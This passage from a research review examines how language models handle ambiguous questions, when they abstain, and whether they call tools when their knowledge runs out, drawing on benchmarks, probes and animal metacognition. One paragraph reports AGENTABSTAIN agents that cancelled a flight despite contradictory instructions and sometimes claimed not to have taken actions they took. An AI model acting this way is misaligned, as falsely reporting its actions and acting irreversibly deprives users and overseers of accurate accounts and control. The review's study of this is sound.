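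The passages helped models recognise ambiguity but made them less likely to ask about it. With the passages, J rose in nine of the ten models, from 0.12 to 0.21 on average, and d′ rose in all six models in the table. Su and Cardie argue that models mostly treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable, which fits the drop in clarifying questions but not the rise in J and d′.

GPT-4.1 had a J of 0.24 when it judged questions and a J of almost zero when it could have asked about them. This gap is real, but much smaller than the one between 75.5% and 0.3%.

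### What the answering test could detect

The answering prompt called for a direct answer, so a model that asked a question instead would have departed from its instructions. The classification also missed some ways of showing that a question is ambiguous. GPT-5 nano had to count a reply as a pure answer if it contained an answer but no refusal or question. A reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* would therefore count as a pure answer, even though it handles the ambiguity well.

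GPT-5 nano's labels are also inconsistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions without passages, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. It should therefore have labeled at least 99.2% as pure answers, but it gave that label to only 91.7%. Errors of this size are larger than the clarification rates. They don't overturn the main result, because even if every reply not labeled a pure answer had contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked only 8% of the time.

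One result in the appendix supports Su and Cardie's interpretation. In a run labelled "refuse if ambiguous", GPT-4.1 still got 52.0% of the ambiguous questions right without passages, compared with 53.2% in the ordinary run. If it had refused the three quarters of these questions that it judged ambiguous, it could have got only about 25% right. So it apparently kept answering questions that it would have called ambiguous if asked.

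### Newer models and simulated users

More recent models also tend to answer rather than ask. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AmbigQA questions without telling them that any might be ambiguous. Each model talked for up to ten turns with a simulated user who had one reading of the question in mind. The user corrected wrong assumptions, answered relevant questions, and told the model to use its best judgement if it asked about anything else.

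Both models usually answered in the first turn. They made 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, and only about 32% and 31% of their conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. A model that never asked and always assumed the same reading of each question could score about the same. The test has 3,649 conversations, one for each reading of its 1,142 questions, so that model would match the user's reading in at most 31% of them. Rare readings count as much as common ones, so assumptions fail more often in this test than they would with real users, who mostly intend the common readings.

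Models ask far more when the prompt offers asking as a choice. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) had ten models decide at each turn of a conversation whether to ask or answer. All 6,120 conversations began with an ambiguous request, and the models chose to ask in 53% to 89% of these first turns. We can infer little from these rates about how often models ask when the prompt doesn't offer that choice.

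The simulated users then replied in one of six ways. The model should answer if the user gave precise information or refused to say more, and ask again if the reply was vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, but eight of the ten did better when they should ask again than when they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly asked again about 94% of the time but answered after only 37% of the precise replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept asking after a refusal, answering only 14.5% of the time.

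Some of these extra questions may have been reasonable, because the researchers set the correct action based on the type of user and didn't check whether each request still lacked something after a precise reply.

They also report a sharp fall in accuracy after the first turn, which seems to be largely a result of the scoring. Claude made the right choice in 75.1% of first turns and 74.8% of second turns. Multiplying these gives 56.2%, and the published second-turn score is 56.3%. The same calculation reproduces the scores of all ten models to within a point. So a conversation apparently counts as correct at the second turn only if the first choice was also right, which lowers the score even for a model that does equally well at both turns.

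### Agents with incomplete instructions

A wrong assumption matters more when a model can act on it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file systems. They used 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one task was complete and consistent, and the other differed by a single change that made it wrong to go ahead. For instance, the first task might name the colleague who should receive a report, while the second leaves out the name.

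An agent passed a pair of tasks only if it carried out the complete task and explicitly refused or asked for clarification on the altered one. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that acted at random would average at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%.

The pairs covered eight kinds of problem, two of which directly concern incomplete requests. On average, the models passed 51% of the pairs with a missing detail and 39% of those with an ambiguous instruction. They did best, at 67%, when they lacked a necessary tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on missing details with 69% but passed only 33% of the ambiguous pairs. When it completed the clear version of a task, it held back on the ambiguous version only about a third of the time. Each kind of problem had between 30 and 39 pairs, and each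 model tried each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

Across all eight kinds, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the complete tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the altered ones, which gives a J of 0.40. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both had a J of about 0.56, but Gemini acted correctly on more of the complete tasks (90.5% against 76.5%) and Claude held back on more of the altered ones (79.0% against 65.4%). Claude was therefore more cautious but no better at telling complete tasks from altered ones. These J values may be somewhat too low, because an agent can fail a complete task through incompetence rather than caution.

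This is much better than the near-zero J for asking about AmbigQA questions, and the tasks may explain part of the difference. An agent can't send an email without a recipient, whereas a model can always give some answer to a question about *Annie*. Liu and colleagues also counted refusals the same as clarifying questions, so their scores don't show how often models asked.

In 17.8% of the runs on altered tasks, the agents neither took the critical action nor told the user about the problem. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed they had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, and by then a clarifying question could no longer save the reservation. The models were not more reliable at holding back when a task involved changing something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of those tasks and on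 61.8% of the tasks that only required a report.

### People often don't ask either

A model that never asks about ambiguous wording may behave much like a person. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in the game Minecraft. In each, an "architect" who could see a target structure had to tell a "builder" how to make it from coloured blocks. The researchers looked at 40 expressions that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks that were all red.

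The conversations contained 182 clarification questions, but the researchers found only one case where an ambiguous expression appeared near the subject of a later question. People mostly asked about details of the task, such as the orientation of the blocks or their color ("what color blocks?"). When a reference was unclear, builders usually tried something and then asked "like that?". Often the ambiguity didn't matter, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without making clear what "that" was.

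After an architect said to do "the same thing on the other side", one human builder guessed and then had to make extensive changes. In the same situation, a language model asked whether it should mirror the blocks. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 expressions that could refer to different objects in the game, while the human builders asked about none. But the prompt required the models to ask if an instruction might be unclear, and the builders had no such requirement. Madge and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' questions would have saved any work.

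### When a stated assumption is better than a question

Whether a model should ask depends on the cost of asking and the cost of guessing wrong, much as the price of help determines when it should use a tool. Suppose that the model knows the answer under every reading, and that the most likely reading is the right one with probability m. If a wrong assumption costs w and a question costs a, the model should ask when

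a < w(1 − m).

If m is 0.8 and a wrong assumption adds two turns to the conversation, asking is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.4 of a turn. A question adds at least one turn, so the model should assume the likely reading. When the mistake would be cancelling the wrong flight, w is so large that even a small doubt justifies a question.

Stating the assumption lowers w. A user who reads "in the 1982 film, it was ..." can see whether the model has picked the right version, while a name alone may leave the user with a false belief. For a short factual question, giving the answer under each reading is often even better, because the user doesn't have to reply.

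Dutta and colleagues measured the drawbacks of asking too much. When they told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions on AmbigQA fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.90 to 4.20 turns. That is more than four extra turns for each wrong assumption avoided. The model repeated itself and kept asking about finer details of points the user had already settled. The share of conversations with neither wrong assumptions nor needless questions fell from 32% to 25%.

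The same instruction worked much better when the task was to draw charts from tables of data. It added only about one turn for each wrong assumption avoided, and the share of trouble-free conversations rose from 20% to 30%. A chart request usually leaves only a few specific choices open, such as which column goes on which axis, so a model can more easily ask about the right thing.

These figures probably understate the value of asking, because the simulated user always noticed a wrong assumption and corrected it. A real user who doesn't know the answer may not notice that the model has answered a different question. The researchers also didn't test whether one reply covering several readings would be better than asking or guessing. They counted each answer in such a reply as a separate assumption.

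### Asking about readings the model knows

Whether a model should ask can also depend on what it knows. According to *What Is a Clarification?*, a model should ask if it knows correct answers under at least two readings of the question, answer if it knows only one, and abstain if it knows none. Two models may therefore be right to respond differently to the same question. Following this rule without outside help requires self-knowledge as well as careful reading, because the model has to tell which of the possible answers it knows.

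In Su and Cardie's results, GPT-4.1 without passages correctly answered 55% of the specific rewrites, or about 2.4 of the average 4.3 readings per ambiguous question, so it often had more than one answer to ask about. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 18.5%, less than one reading per question on average, so under this rule it should have abstained on many of the ambiguous questions.

*What Is a Clarification?* tested the rule on four models, including GPT-5.5. Telling the models to follow it brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to answer, clarify or abstain as appropriate. A longer procedure, CircleClar, worked best in most cases. The model first lists possible answers several times. For each answer, it writes a more specific version of the question that should have that answer, and answers the new question repeatedly. The procedure keeps only the answers that the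 model reliably gives again, and their number determines what the model should do. The answers thus contained information about the models' knowledge that the models didn't fully use when choosing directly.

CircleClar can't catch a wrong answer that a model gives consistently. The rule also seems to let models answer too readily. A model may know that there are several films of *Annie* but remember the cast of only one. Under this rule, it should answer, even though that would mislead a user who meant another film. It would do better to say which film its answer is about.

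## Do models use tools when their own knowledge runs out?

A model that doesn't know an answer can sometimes look it up or calculate it instead of abstaining. Whether it needs a tool depends on what it can do alone, so a calculator call that adds nothing for one model may be the only way another can get the right answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six models attempt the same tasks without tools. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, got 69% of the medium-difficulty tasks right, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B got only 37% of the easy ones right.

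### Needless calls and missing calls

Many benchmarks ignore this difference, because a person or a strong model decides which questions need a tool and the benchmark uses the same labels for every model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, based the labels on each model's own answers. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and a question counted as needing a tool for that model if the model failed even once. They tested four open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which measures how often models repeat common misconceptions. By this definition, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of the arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%.

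A model overuses tools when it calls one for an item it already knows, which counts against positive introspection. It underuses tools when it fails to call one for an item it doesn't know, which counts against negative introspection.

A missing tool call is stronger evidence than a needless one that a model has misjudged what it knows. As the formula for the penalty on seeking help implies, needlessly calling a reliable calculator is hardly a mistake when there is no penalty. A model that fails to call the calculator when it needs to gives up a better chance of being right and gains nothing. Even so, a missing call doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise its ignorance. The model may have recognised it and not acted, or may be bad at writing tool calls.

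### Four small models with a calculator and a search engine

Cheng and colleagues then offered the models a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA. The table shows how often each model made the right choice, with J calculated from the published counts. The researchers emphasise the mismatch rate, which is the share of all questions on which the model made either error.

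| | Known items answered without a call | Unknown items with a call | J | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 76% | 0.31 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 30% | 0.15 | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 26% | 0.12 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 25% | −0.06 | 54.0% |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 32% | 0.14 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66% | 40% | 0.07 | 41.8% |
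| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 43% | 0.22 | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 26% | 0.09 | 32.8% |

The mismatch rate, like any raw share of right or wrong choices, measures self-knowledge poorly. Qwen3-4B has the lowest rate on arithmetic, but its J is only half that of Qwen3-8B. In seven of the eight cases, the model would have had a lower mismatch rate if it had never called a tool. Qwen3-8B's rate on arithmetic, for example, would have fallen from 41.7% to about 14%.

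J is low throughout. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator slightly less often on problems it couldn't reliably solve (25%) than on problems it could (31%). Only Qwen3-8B, on arithmetic, made most of the calls it needed, but it also called the calculator for 45% of the problems it had solved ten times out of ten. Calling the calculator carried no penalty, so these extra calls shouldn't be counted as a failure of positive introspection. The other three models failed to use the calculator on 70% to 75% of the problems they needed it for.

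The definition of need is strict, so the "unknown" items include some that the model usually gets right. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of attempts from five to fifteen, the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a calculator rose from 26% to 35%. The models should still have called the calculator on these problems, because a free calculator is the better choice even for a model that is right 90% of the time.

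The missing searches on TruthfulQA may have a different cause. A model that has absorbed a misconception would be confident in its wrong answer and so have no reason to search.

### Searching for the news

These four models are small, and none is recent. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku) with the search tools their developers provide.

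The researchers used 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were "outside" questions, such as which precious metal had fallen in price by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in India's capital. These were about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended, as far as the researchers knew. The other half were "inside" questions on widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question had a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". Each model answered each question once without tools and once with web search available.

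Without tools, the models abstained on between 43% (Mistral Small) and 77% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the outside questions, but on at most 0.5% of the inside ones. All five got at least 98.5% of the inside questions right, so they recognised nearly everything they knew.

The models did better on the outside questions than their abstention rates suggest. GPT-5 mini answered half of them and got 72% of those right, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The other models were right on 69% to 79% of the outside questions they answered. Many of these questions apparently contained enough information for a good guess. For instance, the question about the precious metal gave the new price, which is typical of gold. The models gave wrong answers to only about 5% to 18% of all the outside questions. We can't say how many of the declined questions they could have worked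 out, because the researchers never made them answer those.

### Two scores for searching

Pathirage and Srijomkwan summarised the results with two scores, each between −1 and 1. The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the outside questions:

NAS = (aware responses − unaware responses) / outside questions.

With search available, a response is "aware" if the model searched and then answered correctly. It is "unaware" if the model didn't search and gave a wrong answer, abstained, or gave a right answer for the wrong reason. Other responses, such as a search followed by a wrong answer, are neutral. Without search, abstentions and well-reasoned right answers are aware, wrong answers are unaware, and right answers for the wrong reason are neutral.

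The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) covers the inside questions:

KIS = (confident and correct responses − wasteful responses) / inside questions.

When search is available, a response counts as confident and correct if the model gives the right answer for the right reason without searching, and as wasteful if the model searches or abstains. When search is unavailable, any response other than a right answer for the right reason counts as wasteful.

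| With search available | Searched on outside questions | Searched on inside questions | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

Gemini is missing because the researchers' software recorded a search for every one of its responses, whether or not it had searched.

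GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched almost exactly when they should have. If we treat outside questions as unknown and inside ones as known, both models have a J of about 0.9. Search raised accuracy on the outside questions from 37% to 83% for GPT-5 mini and from 24% to 83% for Grok 4 Fast. Some of the questions they still missed had wrong answer keys or referred to "the article" without naming it, so searching could not have helped.

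The search rates are easier to interpret than the scores. NAS depends partly on whether a search found the right answer, and KIS depends heavily on how another language model assesses the reasons. Without this judge, GPT-5 mini's KIS would be 0.98 instead of 0.79. The researchers hadn't compared the judge's assessments with people's.

The scoring of abstentions is a more important choice for Mistral Small's NAS. Mistral did not search on 152 outside questions, but it abstained on 90 of them, answered 42 correctly and got only 20 wrong. These abstentions count as unaware, although the same response counts as aware when no search tool is available. Ignoring the judge, Mistral's NAS is −0.38 under the published rules. It would be 0.09 if abstentions were neutral and 0.57 if they counted as aware.

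Mistral's abstentions may show a knowing-doing gap. Declining to guess suggests that the model detected a gap in its knowledge, but it didn't use the search tool that could have filled it. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to answer from its own knowledge and to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received these instructions because of a software error. Grok received them and still searched on 90% of the outside questions, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

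Claude 3.5 Haiku's results probably don't fairly reflect its choices. It often abstained after searching, sometimes because it treated the date in the question as a future date. The researchers suspect that a limit on output length, or the way they extracted answers, kept the search results from reaching its final response.

### Dates in the questions

A model could have made many of these choices just by looking for time cues, such as "2025", "November" or "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan found such cues in 117 of the 200 outside questions but only one of the 200 inside questions. A program that searched whenever it saw one would have a J of 0.58, higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku's 0.53 and Mistral's 0.20.

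The models searched more often when an outside question contained a time cue. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the outside questions with a time cue and 82% of those without one. Grok's rates were 99% and 77%, and Mistral's were 34% and 2%. Without time cues, GPT-5 mini's NAS fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and Grok's fell from 0.85 to 0.57.

Dates therefore seem to explain most of Mistral's few searches, but not most of GPT-5 mini's or Grok's. Those two models still searched on about four fifths of the undated outside questions and almost never on inside ones. But outside questions also ask about one particular event or company, while inside questions could come from a school textbook, so someone who knew nothing about GPT-5 mini could probably tell most of them apart.

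The questions are also a poor test of what one model knows. All five models knew nearly all the inside answers, so a model could do well by recognising what language models in general know. A harder test would use questions that one model can answer and another can't, and check whether each model searches for the ones it can't answer.

### One success in 1,024 attempts

Researchers testing models on mathematics have reported the opposite problem, that models call tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models a Python interpreter, which runs short programs. They tested the models on 1,319 school problems from the GSM8K dataset and 60 much harder ones from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

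To measure how much a model could do alone, Zeng and colleagues had it attempt each problem 1,024 times without the tool and recorded the share of right answers. They then ran each problem eight times with the tool available. The number of calls hardly changed as this share rose, though one would expect it to fall if models recognised what they could do alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time, and often made none on problems it solved alone less than 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", in which models misjudge the limits of what they know.

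They count a problem as within a model's ability if even one of the 1,024 attempts is right, which is a very weak standard for knowing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the problems. A model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts will almost certainly fail on the next one. If using the interpreter would raise its chance of success to 30%, calling it is the right choice unless the drawbacks of the call are almost as large as the benefit of that improvement.

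Zeng and colleagues' analysis leads to the same conclusion. Their condition for a justified call is in effect the formula for the price of help with no penalty for wrong answers, so any improvement justifies a free call. They acknowledge that their 1,024 attempts don't show where the threshold for calling should be. They assume only that a model should make fewer calls on problems it is better at.

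Even this assumption can fail, because the right choice depends on how much the tool helps. On the school problems that Qwen3-8B usually got wrong, the interpreter raised its accuracy only from 8% to 10%. The interpreter helped most on problems that the model solved 20% to 40% of the time without it. A model with good judgement might therefore call the interpreter most often on problems of medium difficulty, and rarely on the hardest ones because it couldn't write a useful program for them.

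The evidence of overuse is stronger on easy problems, where having the tool often made models less accurate. For Qwen3-8B, this happened on problems that it solved alone more than about 80% of the time. A call that makes a right answer less likely is a mistake even when it carries no penalty. On the school problems that it usually solved alone, Gemini 3 Pro got 98% without the interpreter. With the interpreter, it got 86% and averaged 0.86 calls per problem.

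But the calls can't be the only reason accuracy fell. On the problems that were easy for it, GPT-5.2 dropped from 99.3% to 95.0% with an average of only 0.10 calls per problem. At most a tenth of its attempts could have involved a call, so if calls alone caused the drop, more than 40% of those attempts would have had to change from right to wrong. The new prompt or answer format probably lowered accuracy too. Trouble with the format might also explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 supposedly failed more than half of its attempts on 959 of the 1,319 school problems, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B did so on only 227.

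Zeng and colleagues also offered models tools that were irrelevant to the question. The leading models correctly ignored them about 80% of the time, and open models about 63% of the time. This is weak evidence about introspection, as is the models' success in AGENTABSTAIN at detecting that a necessary tool was missing. A model can do both by comparing the task with the list of tools, which requires no self-knowledge.

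### Three reasons to need a tool

Sun and colleagues designed their benchmark, When2Tool, to cover several kinds of self-assessment. It has 18 simulated environments, each with working tools, and every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. There are three reasons why a model might need a tool:

- **Scale.** The model understands the calculation, but the numbers may be too large. Tasks range from 20 + 20 to multiplying numbers in the billions and trillions.
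- **Knowledge.** The model may not have the fact. Tasks range from the capital of France to the year of an invented treaty, the Accord of Velmorath.
- **Execution.** The model knows the rules but may lose track of the steps. Tasks range from predicting the output of a one-line program to following one through dozens of repetitions.

A model cannot already know the invented facts, but it could learn to search whenever a name sounds made up.

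With an ordinary prompt, each of the six models made about 2,100 to 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that models overuse tools by default. This seems right for Llama-3.3-70B, which made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks although it could do about three quarters of them alone. They also cite Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls on the easy tasks, but that model could do only 37% of them alone, so it needed most of those calls. The totals slightly overstate how often models turned to a tool, because some tasks require one call to search and another to read the result.

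The researchers tried to reduce tool calls by changing the prompt. Telling models to use tools only if necessary made almost no difference. Telling them that tools were expensive cut Qwen3-14B's calls by more than half, from 2,211 to 1,020, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 77%. Sun and colleagues describe the reduction as indiscriminate, because accuracy fell far more per avoided call on hard tasks than on easy ones. This is expected, since models can rarely do a hard task without a tool. On average, the models made 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and 0.35 fewer per hard task, so they didn't cut calls entirely at random. The warning didn't state a price, and some models may have overreacted.

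### What activations reveal before a call

Models might make poor choices because they have no information about whether they need a tool, or because they fail to use the information they have. To find out which, Sun and colleagues trained a probe for each model to predict whether the model would fail a task without tools. The probe used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model.

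These scores are high, but recognising a hard task often takes no self-knowledge. A product of two twelve-digit numbers is visibly harder than 20 + 20. The researchers therefore trained a second probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, and used each probe to determine when to steer Qwen3-4B towards a tool call. At one pair of settings that produced almost the same number of calls, the model got 84.8% of the tasks right with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. At those settings, information about general difficulty was nearly as useful as information about this model's own failures. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues.

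Probes were less accurate on ordinary factual questions. When the researchers applied the Qwen3-4B probe to six existing sets of these questions, its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.80, compared with 0.95 on When2Tool. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that probes predicted the need for a tool fairly well on arithmetic problems, with a phi coefficient above 0.4 in many layers of most models, but far fewer positions in the models reached that level on TruthfulQA. They suggest that the length of an arithmetic expression indicates how hard it is, while the wording of a factual question usually doesn't indicate its difficulty.

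The title *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* is therefore too strong, at least for factual questions. The probes show that useful information is present before the call, but this does not establish that the model has self-knowledge.

Asking the model directly also reveals much of this information. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability of "No" to decide when to steer it towards a tool call. With about 0.76 calls per task, the model got 87.1% right, compared with 90.4% when the probe decided.

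### From recognition to action

Cheng and colleagues looked for the point at which a model that recognises it needs a tool fails to call one. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. If the model based its calls on its need for a tool, the two directions should be similar.

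In some middle layers of the Qwen models, they were, but in the late layers they were almost at right angles at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its first word. The same was true of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The cosine of the angle (1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle) was −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for TruthfulQA.

The researchers also tested whether the direction for calling affects what the model does. They shifted the activations along this direction in cases where Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had made the wrong choice. This reversed at least 94% of the wrong choices on arithmetic and between 66% and 99% on TruthfulQA. They did not run this test for the direction that predicts need, so that direction may not influence the model's behaviour.

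The right angle between the probes partly restates the low values of J. The models' tool calls had little relation to their need for tools, so there was no reason to expect probes that predict the two to point the same way.

A better argument comes from comparing the probe's prediction with the model's choice on each question. Cheng and colleagues report that in most mismatches, the probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed and the model did the opposite. They conclude that the main problem lies in getting from recognizing the need to acting on it.

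Their test on new questions supports this for arithmetic, but less clearly for TruthfulQA. They forced the model to call a tool whenever the probe predicted a need for one and prevented calls otherwise, so any remaining mismatches were the probe's errors.

| | Mismatch when the model chose | Mismatch when the probe chose | Minimum share of the model's mismatches where the probe was right |
|---|---|---|---|
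| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

The last column follows from the other two. On TruthfulQA, the probe for Qwen3-8B was wrong on 19.9% of the questions, and the model was wrong on 30.5%. If every probe error fell on a question the model also got wrong, only the remaining 10.6 points, about a third of the mismatches, would be a knowing-doing gap. The true share is probably higher, but these figures don't establish that it is more than half.

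The improvement for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic is also less impressive than it looks. Never using the calculator would have cut this model's mismatch rate to about 14%, so the probe contributed only the further reduction to 9.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, by contrast, never using the calculator would have left the rate at about 41%, and the probe brought it down to 14.8%.

Cheng and colleagues asked models whether a tool was necessary before telling them to answer the question. The models judged this poorly. On arithmetic, the phi coefficient between their yes-or-no judgements and the actual need was at most 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every question in TruthfulQA. However, the models mostly acted on these judgements, and went against them in only 2% to 20% of arithmetic cases. So the main gap in these models is between what a probe can read from their activations and their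 stated judgements or actions. The gap between their stated judgements and their actions is smaller.

Sun and colleagues told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before doing anything else. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote that it intended to call a tool but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 48%. The model had correctly judged whether it needed a tool on many of these tasks, so its failure reflects its ability to follow the tool-call format more than its self-knowledge.

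### Why some studies find too many calls and others too few

The studies define the need for a tool very differently, and none gave the models a definite price for each call during testing.

| | When a tool counts as necessary | Price of a call | Models | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathirage and Srijomkwan | The question is about news published after training | None, though most models were told to search sparingly | Five commercial models | Missing calls by Mistral Small; few errors by GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast |
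| Cheng and colleagues | At least one failure in 10 attempts | None | Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Mostly missing calls |
| Sun and colleagues | Failure when made to answer without tools | None by default; "expensive" in one prompt | Six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters | Needless calls |
| Zeng and colleagues | No success in 1,024 attempts | None | 16 commercial and open models, eight of them with 1,024 attempts | Needless calls |

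Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time. It will almost certainly fail at least once in ten attempts, so by Cheng and colleagues' definition it needs a tool. It will also succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by Zeng and colleagues' definition the problem is within its ability. A tool call would therefore be necessary by the first definition and needless by the second. Sun and colleagues' label would depend on whether the model happened to succeed in the run without tools. These differences help explain why the study with the strictest definition of knowing found too few calls and the one with the loosest found too many.

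The same model also behaves differently in different experiments, which definitions alone can't explain. Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator on 19% of Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems, but averaged 1.65 calls per task on When2Tool. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, and presented the tools differently. How readily a model calls tools therefore depends on the setting as well as the model, and neither figure measures how well the model can tell whether it needs a tool.

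The good results of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast are also compatible with the poor results of the smaller models, because Pathirage and Srijomkwan used questions from the two extremes, with almost nothing in between. Many problems in the other studies fall in the middle, where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On such problems, whether a model should call the tool depends on its chance of success with and without the tool and on the price of the call. A fair test would have to measure both chances and state the price.

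## Is success at these tests introspection?

A model that declines the questions it would get wrong has some information about what it can answer, but its choices don't show what that information is or where it comes from. There are three main explanations.

The model may rely on surface cues in the questions, for example by declining those with rare names or long numbers because such questions are usually hard. In that case, anyone who read the questions could predict its choices, and two models that knew different things would decline the same questions. The model would also still decline a hard-looking question after being taught the answer.

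The model may instead react to a first-order signal, a state that concerns the subject of the question and not the model itself. If it is asked who won a prize, it may spread its probability thinly over ten names. "I don't know" can then become the likeliest thing to write, although nothing in the model represents its own ignorance. Its choices would depend on how spread out its answers are, even when the spread is misleading. If it were asked to name any European capital, it might decline because its probability was divided among dozens of right answers. It would also answer whenever a single wrong name stood out.

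Finally, the model may have an internal state that represents whether it knows the answer. It could then use that state in tasks it had never practised, such as betting against its own answers or telling a user which of five answers to check. It could also decline to answer even when one name stood out, because it represented that name as a guess.

A reliable first-order signal may already count as introspection under the possible-worlds definition, though not for anyone who thinks second-order knowledge requires a concept of knowledge. The Delegate Game's controls for surface cues don't distinguish a first-order signal from self-representation, because either would produce the weak correlation that remained after those controls.

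### The dispute over animals that opt out

Researchers who study animals have argued over first-order signals for decades. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008), held that opting out requires only beliefs and desires about the world that vary in strength, and that the animal does not have to think that it is unsure. On his account, a dolphin that hears a tone close to 2,100 Hz has a weak belief that the tone is the high one and a weak belief that it is lower. It has little expectation of reward from either of the two matching paddles, so it most wants to press the third, which is safe.

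Defenders of animal metacognition reply partly with experiments. J. D. Smith, who led the dolphin study, and his colleagues later gave macaques feedback only after blocks of trials and out of order, so the animals could hardly learn which displays led to a reward. The macaques still opted out of difficult trials. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) taught monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, and the monkeys then bet sensibly in a memory task too. These results are hard to explain as learned reactions to particular sights or sounds.

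Carruthers can accept both results, however, because beliefs vary in strength in every task. A monkey could learn to bet high when its belief is strong, whether the belief comes from seeing or remembering. The defenders also argue that metacognition doesn't require a concept of belief. In their view, an animal is monitoring itself if it uses the strength of its own belief to control what it does next. This is a reasonable use of the word "metacognition", but it doesn't refute Carruthers' account of the mechanism.

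His account fits language models well. A model's next-token probabilities give it a first-order signal for every question, and "I don't know" competes directly with the candidate answers. Ackerman's version of the Delegate Game with a separate decision to answer or delegate removes this competition, but the model could still base that decision on how strongly it favours an answer.

The experiments with macaques apply less well to language models. A researcher can explain a new response to a model in one sentence, so a model's success with it is weaker evidence of introspection than a monkey's. Models are also trained on a great deal of human writing about which questions are hard, which gives them surface cues that monkeys lack.

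### Predicting one's own behaviour

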